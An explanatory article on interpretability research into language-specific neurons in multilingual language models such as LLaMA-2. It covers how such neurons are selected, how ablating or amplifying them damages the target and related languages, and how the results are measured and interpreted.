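# Side effects of ablating or amplifying language-specific neurons in multilingual language models

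## Language-specific neurons and how side effects are measured

Language-specific neurons are units inside a multilingual language model that respond mostly to text in one language. Models such as Meta's Llama series learn many languages in a single set of parameters, and nobody assigns any part of the network to a particular language. Two research groups nevertheless reported that a small share of the units is specific to particular languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, found that switching off such units made the model worse at the corresponding language. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, forced such units to activate and changed the language in which the model wrote.

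Ablating or amplifying language-specific neurons often has unintended effects. Switching off French neurons can also harm Spanish or weaken the model's ability to reason and recall facts, and amplifying neurons can make the model write in the wrong language. These side effects are evidence about whether a neuron labeled "French" serves only French. The strength of this evidence depends on how the experimenters selected the neurons, intervened on them, and measured the damage.

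### What a feed-forward neuron computes

All these models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A neuron is one unit of the feed-forward part. In its plain form, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's vector and applies a fixed curve called the activation function. The result scales the neuron's output vector, which the layer adds to the token's vector. The simplest activation function replaces every negative sum with zero, which turns the neuron off.

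Llama models use a gated version. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several gated layers against the plain one at equal parameter count and found slightly better predictions (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677 for one common variant, SwiGLU), without offering a reason for the gain. The gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two. For a single neuron, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets out, this means three weight vectors: a gate vector g, an input vector u and an output vector v. Given a token's normalised vector x, the neuron adds

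Swish(g·x) × (u·x) × v

where g·x and u·x are weighted sums and Swish(s) = s / (1 + e^(−s)), a curve that stays close to s for large positive sums and close to zero for large negative ones. Suppose u·x is 1.5. If g·x is 2, the gate value is 1.76 and the neuron adds 2.64 times v. If g·x is −2, the gate value is −0.24 and the neuron still adds −0.36 times v.

Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active when its gate value exceeds zero, and "activation" in this literature usually means the gate value before multiplication by u·x. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, a later Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the gate value is positive only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time the neuron counts as off, though its gate value is usually slightly negative rather than exactly zero.

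This arithmetic allows one neuron to serve several purposes. Its gate vector might give a high sum on French articles, on Spanish words with similar spelling and on dates in any language, and each time the neuron would add its output vector v to the token's vector. A neuron that contributes to several unrelated things is called mixed, or polysemantic, and ablating it removes all of those contributions.

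### Choosing the neurons

Language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, is the method of Tang and colleagues, and it starts from how often a neuron fires. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and recorded, for every neuron, the share p(k) of tokens in language k on which the activation exceeded zero. Dividing each share by the sum of the shares over all languages gives proportions q(k) that add up to one. The score is the entropy of those proportions:

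LAPE = −Σ q(k) ln q(k)

Entropy measures how evenly a neuron's firing is spread across languages. It is zero when the neuron fires on only one language and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, when the neuron fires equally often on all of them. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They then set a threshold at the 95th percentile of all firing probabilities, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and assigned a neuron to a language only if it fired on more than that share of the language's tokens.

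Four invented neurons in a model with three languages show what the score rewards.

| Invented neuron | Fires on French | Fires on Spanish | Fires on Japanese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Shared | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| General | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Rare | 0.006 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.32 |

For the clean neuron, the shares add up to 0.65, so the proportions are 0.923, 0.046 and 0.031, and the three entropy terms are 0.074, 0.142 and 0.107. For the shared neuron, the shares add up to 1.17, the proportions are 0.513, 0.470 and 0.017, and the terms are 0.342, 0.355 and 0.070. The method needs a threshold because the rare neuron scores as well as the clean one although it hardly fires.

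The shared neuron scores worse than the clean one but can still pass LAPE's 1% cutoff, because the cutoff is relative. With the seven languages that Tang and colleagues used for LLaMA-2, the maximum score is 1.95. A neuron that fires equally on two languages and never on the others scores 0.69, which is low enough to pass if cleaner neurons are scarce. Accordingly, they describe their neurons as specific to "one or two" languages. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, LAPE selected around 23,000 neurons, while the counts for the separate languages add up to 34,527, or about one and a half language labels per neuron.

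The formula has two more limits. First, it measures how often a neuron fires, not how much the firing matters, and a neuron active on 3% of Spanish tokens could be important for those tokens. Second, it compares activity only across languages, so a neuron that fires on French and also helps with arithmetic in French gets the same score as one that handles French spelling.

Kojima and colleagues treated each unit as a detector of the target language. They took 500 texts in each of six languages, averaged each unit's output over the tokens of each text, and ranked the 3,000 texts by that average. They scored each ranking by its average precision. To calculate this, they took each text in the target language, found the fraction of texts ranked at or above it that were in that language, and averaged those fractions. For example, if two of six texts are French, a unit scores 1 if the French texts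 rank first and second, (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75 if they rank first and fourth, and (1/5 + 2/6)/2 = 0.27 if they rank last. They kept the 1,000 units with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, reasoning that a unit whose output is reliably low for French also carries information about French.

Their units include more than neurons in the sense used here. They count 1,359,872 units in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, while Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 feed-forward neurons in the same model. The ranking must therefore include other outputs, probably attention outputs.

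The two methods also treat sharing differently. When French is the target, average precision counts every Spanish text as a wrong answer, so a unit with high output on both languages scores about one half and usually loses its place to more selective units. Kojima and colleagues report that the sets for any two languages overlap by less than 5%, but some of that separation comes from the method itself. Their appendix also has larger values. In the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model, the related languages Spanish and French share 168 of 2,000 units, or 8.4%, despite the penalty on sharing. Two random sets of that size would share about 18, or more if both sets were concentrated in the same layers, as these are.

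### Interventions and the random control

Selection shows only that a neuron's activity correlates with a language. To learn what the neuron does, researchers change its activation while the model runs. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, so a gated neuron adds nothing to the output, whatever the value of u·x. Mean patching sets the activation to the neuron's average on the other languages, which removes the activity specific to the target language but keeps the neuron within its usual range. To amplify neurons, Tang and colleagues raised activations to their average on the desired language, while Kojima and colleagues fixed each unit at its median on texts in that language, regardless of the input.

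The result of an ablation can depend on whether neurons are set to zero or to their mean. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested both on the same 188 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing them raised the model's prediction error on English (negative log-likelihood, explained below) by 0.011, while mean patching raised it by 1.466. Zero ablation alone would have made these neurons look irrelevant to English. It had little effect because most of them have a slightly negative average activation on English text, so zero is an ordinary value for them.

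Changing thousands of neurons may do some harm whichever neurons they are, so an experiment needs a control that applies the same intervention to a random set of equal size. Tang and colleagues switched off random neurons in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, grade the answers out of ten. The grades moved by at most 0.26, rising in three languages and falling in the other three. Side effects smaller than that are therefore weak evidence that the choice of neurons mattered.

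A random control set should at least match the selected neurons in number, but matching the number alone doesn't account for where the neurons are. LAPE neurons are concentrated in the first and last layers. In the same model, the second layer has roughly 7,000 of them, while each layer from the fifth to the forty-seventh has only about 100. Neurons drawn at random from the whole network are mostly in the middle layers, so they test a different part of the model. The 2026 paper used a stricter control for mean patching. It matched the number of random neurons to the number of selected ones in each layer and shifted each neuron by the same distance, measured in that neuron's own standard deviations. Averaged over seven target languages, shifting the random neurons raised the error by 0.013 on both the target language and the others, while shifting the selected neurons raised it by 1.198 on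 the target language and 0.006 on the others.

### The damage matrix and selectivity

Most experiments measure harm by how much worse the model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each token that comes next in a test text. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the NLL. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has an NLL of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Changes in perplexity are harder to compare between languages than changes in NLL, because they depend on the starting perplexity. Going from 5 to 10 and going from 20 to 40 both raise the NLL by 0.69, but the second change is four times as large in perplexity.

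Researchers collect the results in a damage matrix. Each row is the language whose neurons they ablated, each column is the language of the test text, and each cell is the increase in NLL or perplexity. The invented example below uses NLL, and its last row shows the effect of ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Ablated | Tested on French | Tested on Spanish | Tested on Japanese |
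|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Japanese | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.30 |
| Random set | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The diagonal from top left shows the on-target damage. Ablating French neurons multiplies perplexity on French by about 2.5 (e to the power 0.90) and on Spanish by 1.35. The matrix need not be symmetric, and here ablating Spanish neurons harms French slightly more than ablating French neurons harms Spanish. The cells of 0.02 are no larger than those in the random row, so only the side effects between French and Spanish need explaining.

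Selectivity condenses the matrix into one number. Writing D(i, j) for the damage to language j from ablating the neurons of language i,

selectivity = average of D(i, i) ÷ average of D(i, j) over all pairs with j ≠ i

In the example, the on-target average is (0.90 + 0.80 + 1.30)/3 = 1.00. The six off-target cells add up to 0.72 and average 0.12, so selectivity is 8.3. High selectivity means the damage is concentrated in the target language.

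The overall selectivity of 8.3 doesn't describe any of the three languages well, since Japanese alone has a selectivity of 65, French 5.6 and Spanish 4.4. Averaging these three ratios, instead of dividing the two averages, would give 25 from the same matrix. The difference between these methods probably explains why the 2026 paper reports 198 in one table and 274 in another, where it is labelled a mean across languages, for what appears to be the same experiment. The ratio is also unstable when off-target damage is very small. For one subset of neurons, off-target damage rounds to 0.001 and selectivity reaches 461, which a tiny change in the off-target result would halve or double. A high ratio can also come from an ablation that had little effect, since on-target damage of 0.01 and off-target damage of 0.0001 give a selectivity of 100.

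For tests with right and wrong answers, the corresponding measure is the loss of above-chance margin, where the margin is accuracy minus the score expected from guessing. Suppose the three-language model takes a test with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. It scores 65% in French, 61% in Spanish and 49% in Japanese before ablation, and 45%, 55% and 48% after the French neurons are ablated. The French margin falls from 40 points to 20, a loss of half. The Spanish margin falls from 36 to 30, a loss of a sixth, and the Japanese margin falls from 24 to 23, a loss of about 4%.

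Raw accuracy can understate serious damage on multiple-choice tests, because a model earns some points by guessing. On Belebele, a reading test with four options, Llama-3.1-8B averages 47.0% over seven languages, and intervening on the neurons selected in the 2026 paper lowers its accuracy in the target language by 4.94 points. Guessing would score 25%, so the drop is 22% of the model's average margin above chance. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems with free numerical answers, guessing scores almost nothing, so the margin above chance is close to the raw accuracy.

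### Four explanations of off-target damage

If ablating one language's neurons harms another language more than ablating random neurons does, the most direct explanation is that the two languages share neurons, and that no subset of the selected neurons could be ablated to harm one language and spare the other. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of their Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, and attributed this to the characters the two scripts share. If sharing causes the harm, it should be greatest between languages whose sets of neurons overlap most.

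The selected set may also mix many language-specific neurons with a minority of shared ones that cause the side effects. If so, splitting the set should separate on-target from off-target damage. The 2026 paper split the 4,587 neurons that LAPE picks in Llama-3.1-8B according to whether a newer selection method also chose them. Intervening on the 989 neurons that both methods picked raised the error on Wikipedia text by 0.265 on target and 0.001 off target. For the other 3,598, the increases were 0.103 on target and 0.021 off target. At least in this model, much of LAPE's off-target damage comes from neurons that the newer method leaves out.

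Alternatively, the intervention itself may do the harm by putting the network into states it never enters on real text. Later layers were not trained on the activations that result from fixing thousands of neurons at one value for every token. Kojima and colleagues found that overriding more neurons made the target language more likely up to about 1,000 to 10,000 neurons. Beyond that, text quality declined and, at the extreme, sentences collapsed. If the intervention itself is the cause, the damage should spread over all languages, and equally large shifts to random neurons should reproduce it. The displacement-matched control described above caused almost no damage, which counts against this explanation for mean patching of a few thousand neurons but leaves it open for zero ablation and strong amplification.

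Lastly, the scoring may be at fault if it counts a right answer in the wrong language as an error. Tang and colleagues graded language and content separately. The unmodified 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40% of the time. Amplifying the Indonesian neurons raised that to 99%, but the content grade rose only from 4.16 to 4.28 out of ten. A test that accepted only Indonesian answers would have recorded a large gain in ability. Such a test can also exaggerate the loss of ability when ablation pushes a model towards English. NLL has the same problem, because a model that has merely become more likely to continue in English will also give French tokens less probability. The mathematics test in the 2026 paper avoids most of the problem because it takes the last number in the output as the answer, so a correct solution counts whatever language the working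 is in.

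## Damage to related languages when one language's neurons are ablated in LLaMA-2

Tang and colleagues published LAPE in August 2024 and used ablation to test whether the neurons it selects matter. They tested LLaMA-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and BLOOM (7.1 billion) in English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese, but left out Japanese for BLOOM, which was not trained on it. English makes up 89.7% of LLaMA-2's training data, and none of the other six languages exceeds 0.16%.

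Each language's selected neurons were set to zero in turn, and perplexity was measured on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, all from after September 2022 so that neither model had trained on it. The 1% of neurons that LAPE selects covers all seven languages together, so each ablation is much smaller. In the 70-billion-parameter model, ablating Spanish switches off 6,154 of 2.29 million neurons, or 0.27%, and ablating English switches off only 836.

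Tang and colleagues concluded that ablating the neurons LAPE selects for a language mostly raises perplexity in that language, "with negligible effects on others", except that ablating Chinese or Japanese neurons harmed the other language as well. Other ways of choosing what to ablate gave less language-specific results. When they ranked neurons by average activation instead of how often they fired, ablating the Indonesian neurons also harmed Spanish. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on instructions in each language, then zeroed the parameters that had changed little for one or two languages but a lot for the others. This produced no clear language pattern, and neither did ablating random neurons.

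### Losses in graded answers

A second test in the same paper fits this conclusion less well. Tang and colleagues translated open-ended questions from Vicuna, a set of prompts for evaluating chatbots, leaving out mathematics and coding. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 answered the translated questions before and after each ablation, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table below gives the starting grades and the points lost after each ablation, calculated from the published grades.

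| Neurons ablated | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting grade) | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.61 | 1.69 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
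| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.02 |

All 30 off-target grades fell, and 25 of them fell by more than 0.26 points, the largest change from ablating random neurons. The average loss was 1.39 points on target and 0.63 off target, a selectivity ratio of only 2.2. The results have no English column, so they don't show how much these ablations harm the model's best language.

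Ablating the Spanish neurons lowered the Spanish grade from 3.51 to 2.01 (a loss of 1.50 points, or 43%) and the French grade from 4.19 to 2.57 (1.62 points, or 39%). Ablating the Japanese neurons lowered the Japanese grade from 2.86 to 1.84 (1.02 points, or 36%) and the Chinese grade from 4.30 to 3.21 (1.09 points, or 25%). In both cases, the related language lost slightly more points than the target language but a smaller share of its starting grade. These differences in points are well within the range that random ablation produced, so they don't show that French depends on the Spanish neurons more than Spanish does. The losses themselves are four to six times the largest change from random ablation.

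The damage to distant languages varies and can be close to zero. Ablating French neurons lowered the Japanese grade by 0.10 points, or 3% of its starting value, while ablating Spanish neurons lowered the Chinese grade by 0.79 points, or 18%.

Off-target losses are larger on average between languages that share written characters, and largest between French and Spanish, which also belong to the same language family. The average loss between French and Spanish is 1.42 points. The other pairs among the four languages written in Latin letters average 0.77, although Vietnamese and Indonesian are not related to each other or to French and Spanish. Chinese and Japanese, which are unrelated but share many characters, average 0.82. Pairs of one Latin-script language and either Chinese or Japanese average 0.42.

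### Why perplexity and graded answers disagree

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement. Tang and colleagues reported the diagonal pattern in perplexity for the 70-billion-parameter model too, and they found that neurons in larger models tend to be more specialised for a single language. If anything, the model whose outputs GPT-4 graded should have had less spillover than the smaller ones.

The scales are probably part of the explanation. Perplexity has no upper limit, so severe on-target damage can make every other entry in the matrix look small. Suppose that ablating Spanish neurons raises the NLL by 1.5 on Spanish and by 0.2 on French, and that both languages start at a perplexity of 6. Spanish perplexity then rises to 26.9 and French to 7.3. The French increase of 1.3 looks negligible beside the Spanish increase of 20.9, even though it is a 22% rise.

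Grades distort the comparison in the opposite direction because they can't fall below 1. Spanish started at 3.51, so it could lose at most 2.51 points. As a share of the points each language could lose, the Spanish ablation removed 60% for Spanish and 51% for French, and the Japanese ablation removed 55% for Japanese and 33% for Chinese. With this correction, the gap between damage to the ablated language and damage to the related one is wider, but the damage to both related languages is still substantial.

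The two tests also differ in the text the model predicts from. Perplexity measures how well it predicts each token given the correct preceding text, but when it writes an answer, it continues from its own output, so small errors can build up. Suppose an ablation changes the model's top-ranked next token at one French position in 500. Average perplexity might hardly change, since such changes happen most easily where two tokens were almost equally likely. Yet a 300-token answer would have a 45% chance of containing at least one such change, and if that token is an English word or a grammatical mistake, the model generates the rest of the answer from text that includes it.

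GPT-4 may also have marked down answers in the wrong language. Even before any ablation, LLaMA-2 answered French questions in French only 73% of the time, so an ablation that pushed it further towards English could have looked like a loss of quality. However, when Tang and colleagues amplified the Vietnamese neurons, the share of answers in Vietnamese rose from 60% to 97%, while the content grade fell from 3.70 to 3.57. This suggests that GPT-4 did not penalize the wrong language heavily, unless the amplification also did harm that offset the gain from answering in Vietnamese.

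The random control may make the off-target losses look more meaningful than they are. Of the 4,980 Vietnamese neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model, 1,589 are in the second layer, where a random set of the same size would have about 62. Removing that many neurons so early might disrupt the processing of any language, which would explain some of the losses between unrelated languages. It does not explain why French and Spanish each lost about a point after the Vietnamese ablation, while Chinese lost 0.37 and Japanese 0.12.

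Even with these explanations, some spillover remains. The perplexity results support the claim that ablation harms text prediction much more in the target language than in others, which is narrower than the claim Tang and colleagues made. They don't establish that the model can still write as well in the other languages as it did before ablation.

### Neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese, and by French and Spanish

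Tang and colleagues' Chinese and Japanese sets share about a quarter of their neurons, so ablating one language's set also removes about a quarter of the other's. If that figure holds for the 70-billion-parameter model, the damage is more than proportional to the overlap. Chinese lost 1.84 points when its own neurons were ablated and 1.09 when the Japanese ones were, so the Japanese ablation did 59% as much damage to Chinese as the Chinese ablation did. The Chinese ablation did 54% as much damage to Japanese as the Japanese ablation did.

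The shared neurons may be more important than the rest, or many neurons labelled only as Japanese may also contribute to Chinese. For example, a neuron that fires on 70% of Japanese tokens, 40% of Chinese tokens and nothing else has an entropy of 0.66, lower than that of a neuron split evenly between two languages. It would get a Japanese label but no Chinese one, because 40% is below LAPE's threshold of 51.5% for this model. Ablating it would affect 40% of Chinese tokens, but it would not count towards the overlap.

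The same comparison gives even higher figures for French and Spanish. Ablating the Spanish neurons damaged the model's French writing 96% as much as ablating the French neurons did, and ablating the French neurons damaged its Spanish writing 81% as much as ablating the Spanish neurons did.

In a further experiment, Tang and colleagues raised the proportion of neurons classed as language-specific from 0 to 10% and ablated the French ones at each step. Perplexity on French rose considerably, and Spanish was the only other language with more than limited damage. A higher proportion includes neurons that fire more evenly across languages, so some increase in damage to other languages is expected. But ablating general-purpose neurons should also have harmed Chinese and Vietnamese, so the concentration of damage in Spanish suggests that many of the added neurons serve French and Spanish in particular.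 Tang and colleagues commented that a related language "would be severely harmed", which is hard to reconcile with negligible effects on other languages.

### Separating specific, related and general neurons

LAPE's labels do not distinguish a neuron that serves only Spanish from one that serves Spanish and French. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025, introduced a three-way classification to separate them. They changed the LAPE score to

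score = entropy − λ × (highest firing probability in any language)

and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. The added term favours neurons that fire often in at least one language, even if they also fire in several others. Zhang and colleagues set the weight λ so that neurons active in every language would not enter this selection. They then counted the languages in which each neuron's firing probability was in the top 5% of all firing probabilities. With ten languages, a neuron that passes this threshold in one language is language-specific, one that passes in two to nine is language-related, and one that passes in all ten is general.

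Zhang and colleagues tested the classification on MistralMathOctopus, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for mathematics in several languages, instead of on LLaMA-2. They selected neurons by their activity on answers to mathematics problems and measured accuracy on MGSM. They counted an answer as correct only if both the number and the language were right, so a drop in accuracy can come from answers in the wrong language as well as from wrong numbers.

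For each language, Zhang and colleagues first switched off its specific neurons, then also its related neurons, and finally the general neurons as well. The averages below, calculated from their accuracy matrices, are in percentage points. Before ablation, average accuracy was 57.8%.

| Neurons ablated | Average loss in the ablated language | Average loss in the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 4.4 | −0.2 (a slight gain) |
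| Specific and related | 26.1 | 3.0 |
| Specific, related and general | 36.8 | 19.5 |

Ablating only a language's specific neurons caused almost no side effects, but for most languages it also did little damage to the target language itself. Thai lost 22 points and Bengali 9, while Spanish, Chinese and Japanese lost one point at most. Most of the damage occurred when the related neurons were ablated too. This may be partly because of the number of neurons removed. Non-English languages have on average 613 specific neurons and 2,006 related ones, so the combined set is more than four times as large as the specific set. Even so, neurons that fire strongly in only one language seem to contribute little to most languages' performance in this model.

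Zhang and colleagues reported that ablating one language's related neurons has no significant impact on other languages, and they inferred that these neurons are spread fairly evenly over many languages. If a language shares different neurons with each of its neighbours, ablating its set removes only a few from any one of them. The average off-target loss of 3.0 points seems to support this, but the loss is concentrated among Chinese, Japanese, Bengali and Thai. It averages 17.6 points among those four languages, compared with 0.7 for the other 78 pairings.

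Within the group of four, some side effects are as large as the intended effect. Ablating Bengali's specific and related neurons lowered accuracy by 36 points in Bengali, 40 in Thai and 32 in Japanese. Thai started at 53.2%, so it kept only about a quarter of its accuracy. The three languages belong to different families and use different scripts, and the experiment doesn't test why they depend on the same neurons. One possibility is that the model's tokenizer breaks many of their characters into raw bytes, which would make the input to the early layers more similar across these scripts.

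The Chinese-Japanese spillover that Tang and colleagues found in LLaMA-2 therefore also appears in a different model, with a different selection method and task. Ablating Chinese neurons lowered the Japanese score by 19 points, and ablating Japanese neurons lowered the Chinese score by 23. The French-Spanish spillover does not recur, as each ablation lowered the other language's score by only 2 points. The Spanish ablation is a weak test, because Spanish itself lost only 4 points. The French ablation is a better one, because French lost 15.

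Several differences between the studies could explain this. A correct number in clumsy French still counts as correct on MGSM, whereas GPT-4 would mark down clumsy French in an open-ended answer. The neurons French and Spanish share may also be active in all ten languages, in which case they would be classified as general neurons. When Zhang and colleagues ablated the general neurons along with the Spanish ones, French lost 15 points, but Russian lost 17 and Chinese 22, so there is no sign of a special tie between French and Spanish among the general neurons either.

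English is an exception in both studies. Ablating its specific and related neurons lowered its score by only one point, and it has far fewer of them than the other languages, with 46 specific and 603 related neurons on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that English shares its neurons with nearly every other language, so the method classes them as general. Zero ablation may also understate the importance of English neurons, since in Llama-3.1-8B some that seemed irrelevant when set to zero caused heavy damage when mean-patched.

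The classification also shows a difference between scripts. After ablation of their specific and related neurons, the five languages written in Latin letters (English, Spanish, French, German and Swahili) lost 8 points on average, and the other five lost 44. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues found a similar contrast in *Language Arithmetics*, using LAPE on newer models and 21 languages. Neurons for non-Latin scripts were more specialised, and related languages had overlapping sets of neurons.

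### Shared script or kinship

Ablations in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) suggest that LAPE neurons respond largely to script. In Llama-3.2-1B, LAPE identified mostly different neurons for Hindi sentences in their native script than for the same sentences in Latin letters. Setting the neurons found only for the native script to their English averages cut perplexity to 31% of its original value, because the model switched to English. Doing the same to neurons found for both scripts changed perplexity by 5%. These ablations did not test spillover to related languages, but a shared alphabet would explain why ablating Vietnamese neurons in LLaMA-2 harmed French and Spanish, which are unrelated to Vietnamese. Kinship, or the similar vocabulary that comes with it, probably adds to the harm, since ablating French neurons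 harmed Spanish, and vice versa, almost twice as much as ablations did in other Latin-script pairs.

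## Deleting one language's parameters compared with deleting those all languages share

An ablation can remove individual parameters, or weights, instead of whole neurons. Each neuron has thousands of weights in its gate, input and output vectors, and the attention part of each layer has millions more. In *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) set individual weights to zero in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. They call a set of weights scattered through the network a "region". Deleting a core region that mattered for all languages destroyed the model's ability to predict text in any of 30 languages, while deleting one language's region mostly harmed that language and its close relatives.

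### Ranking weights by importance

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained the model further on text in Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese, using up to 100,000 samples per language. During this training they estimated how much the prediction error would change if a given weight were zero. Testing billions of weights one at a time would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

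importance = |weight × gradient|

A weight's gradient is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. If a weight is 0.02 and its gradient is 0.5, setting it to zero should change the error by about 0.01. This estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the weight moves to zero and that every other weight stays fixed, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of deleting millions of weights at once.

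To find the core, they added up each weight's importance across the six languages and took the top 1% of weights in each matrix (3% or 5% in some runs). In the smaller model, 1% is more than 60 million weights.

To isolate a single-language region, they took the top 1% of weights for that language and dropped any that ranked in the top or bottom 1% for any of the other five. For example, a weight in the top 0.5% for Russian would be dropped from the Russian region if it ranked 0.8% from the top for Spanish, but not if it ranked 1.2% from the top. The region therefore holds at most 1% of the weights, though the paper doesn't give its exact size.

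### Deleting the Russian region

The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity before and after deleting the Russian region chosen using 100,000 samples. The last column shows the change in perplexity after deleting a random 1% of weights, calculated from a separate experiment in the same paper.

| Language | Before | Russian region deleted | Change | Change, random 1% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
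| Russian | 12.06 | 41.38 | +243% | 0.0% |
| Ukrainian | 9.41 | 22.62 | +140% | +4.3% |
| Italian | 14.86 | 16.27 | +9.5% | +5.0% |
| Portuguese | 15.32 | 16.42 | +7.2% | +4.0% |
| Persian | 6.51 | 6.89 | +5.9% | +4.2% |
| Spanish | 17.08 | 17.89 | +4.8% | +5.6% |
| Arabic | 6.77 | 7.07 | +4.4% | +3.7% |
| Vietnamese | 5.82 | 6.08 | +4.4% | +3.3% |
| Chinese | 8.56 | 8.88 | +3.7% | +3.0% |
| Korean | 4.97 | 5.15 | +3.7% | +2.6% |
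| Japanese | 10.89 | 11.12 | +2.1% | +2.8% |

Deleting the Russian region badly damages performance in only one other language, Ukrainian. Its NLL rises by 0.88, about 70% of the 1.23 rise for Russian. For the other nine languages, perplexity rises by 5.1% on average, not much more than the 3.8% from deleting random weights. The random set is probably larger than the Russian region, so a random set of equal size would do somewhat less harm. Selectivity for this deletion is 9.3 with Ukrainian included and 25 without it.

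Deleting the regions of the other five languages gave similar results, though the amount of damage to the target language varied widely. In the table below, "×2" means that perplexity doubled.

| Region deleted | Target language | Other languages most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | ×19.9 | Persian ×6.7 |
| Vietnamese | ×4.8 | None above ×1.12 |
| Spanish | ×3.8 | Italian ×1.8, Portuguese ×1.8 |
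| Russian | ×3.4 | Ukrainian ×2.4 |
| Korean | ×2.6 | Japanese ×1.4 |
| Chinese | ×1.4 | Japanese ×1.2 |

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the spillover to similar letters or sentence structure. Persian uses the Arabic script and has borrowed many Arabic words but is not related to Arabic, so its losses suggest that the cause is script or vocabulary rather than kinship. Script can't explain why deleting the Korean region damages Japanese, though the two languages have similar grammar.

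### Exam questions in Arabic and English

The same paper tested the damaged models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU, a general-knowledge test in English, and ArabicMMLU, a similar test in Arabic. The reported ArabicMMLU accuracy covers only questions whose correct answer is not option A. Deleting the Arabic region cut that accuracy from 25.6% to 1.5%, compared with 26.7% after deleting the Vietnamese region.

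The drop to 1.5% is more likely to come from a change in how the model picks an option than from a loss of Arabic knowledge. Guessing would score 20% to 25%, depending on the number of options. The intact model was already close to that, so it had little knowledge to lose, and a model that had only lost its knowledge should still score near chance. Deleting the Arabic region raised the average probability of option A from 0.36 to 0.64, and a model that nearly always answers A will get almost every one of these questions wrong. The result shows that the deletion disrupts the model's handling of Arabic prompts, but not that it erases facts.

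A small generation test supports the first part of that reading. With its Arabic region removed, the model still correctly completed "There are 365 days in a year and 12" in English and Chinese, but produced meaningless characters in Arabic.

The intact model scored 42.46% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy fell to 39.27% without the Arabic region and to 39.68% without the Vietnamese one. These drops removed 18% and 16% of the model's margin above chance, though Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call the effect minimal. If they used the full test of about 14,000 questions, the drops are too large to be sampling noise. The paper has no MMLU score after random deletion, so deleting any set of that many weights might cause similar drops. The two regions do nearly equal harm, which fits general damage better than a specific link between Arabic and the knowledge MMLU tests.

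### Deleting the shared core

Deleting the top 1% of core weights did far more damage. Perplexity rose from 12 to 17.6 million in Russian and from 7.7 to about 513,000 in English, and none of the 30 languages ended below 130,000. A model that gave equal probability to each of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000. The damaged model did worse because it gave high probability to wrong tokens.

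The core has no settled definition. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by the same group (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), defined it as the weights that changed least, relative to their original size, during training on the same six languages. Disturbing 3% of the weights chosen this way also pushed perplexity above 25,000 in all 30 languages. Both definitions favour large weights. Under the 2023 definition, a given change is a smaller proportion of a large weight, and the 2024 formula multiplies by the weight's size. The two definitions may therefore have selected some of the same critical weights.

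Much smaller changes could also severely damage the model. A token's vector in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has 5,120 dimensions, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues randomised the weights belonging to one dimension at a time in every layer. Randomising the weights for dimensions 2100 and 4743 did far more damage than for any others, while doing so for two randomly chosen dimensions made almost no difference. Resetting just one weight for dimension 2100, in the step that rescales the first layer's input, raised perplexity on Chinese from 5.9 to 83,224.

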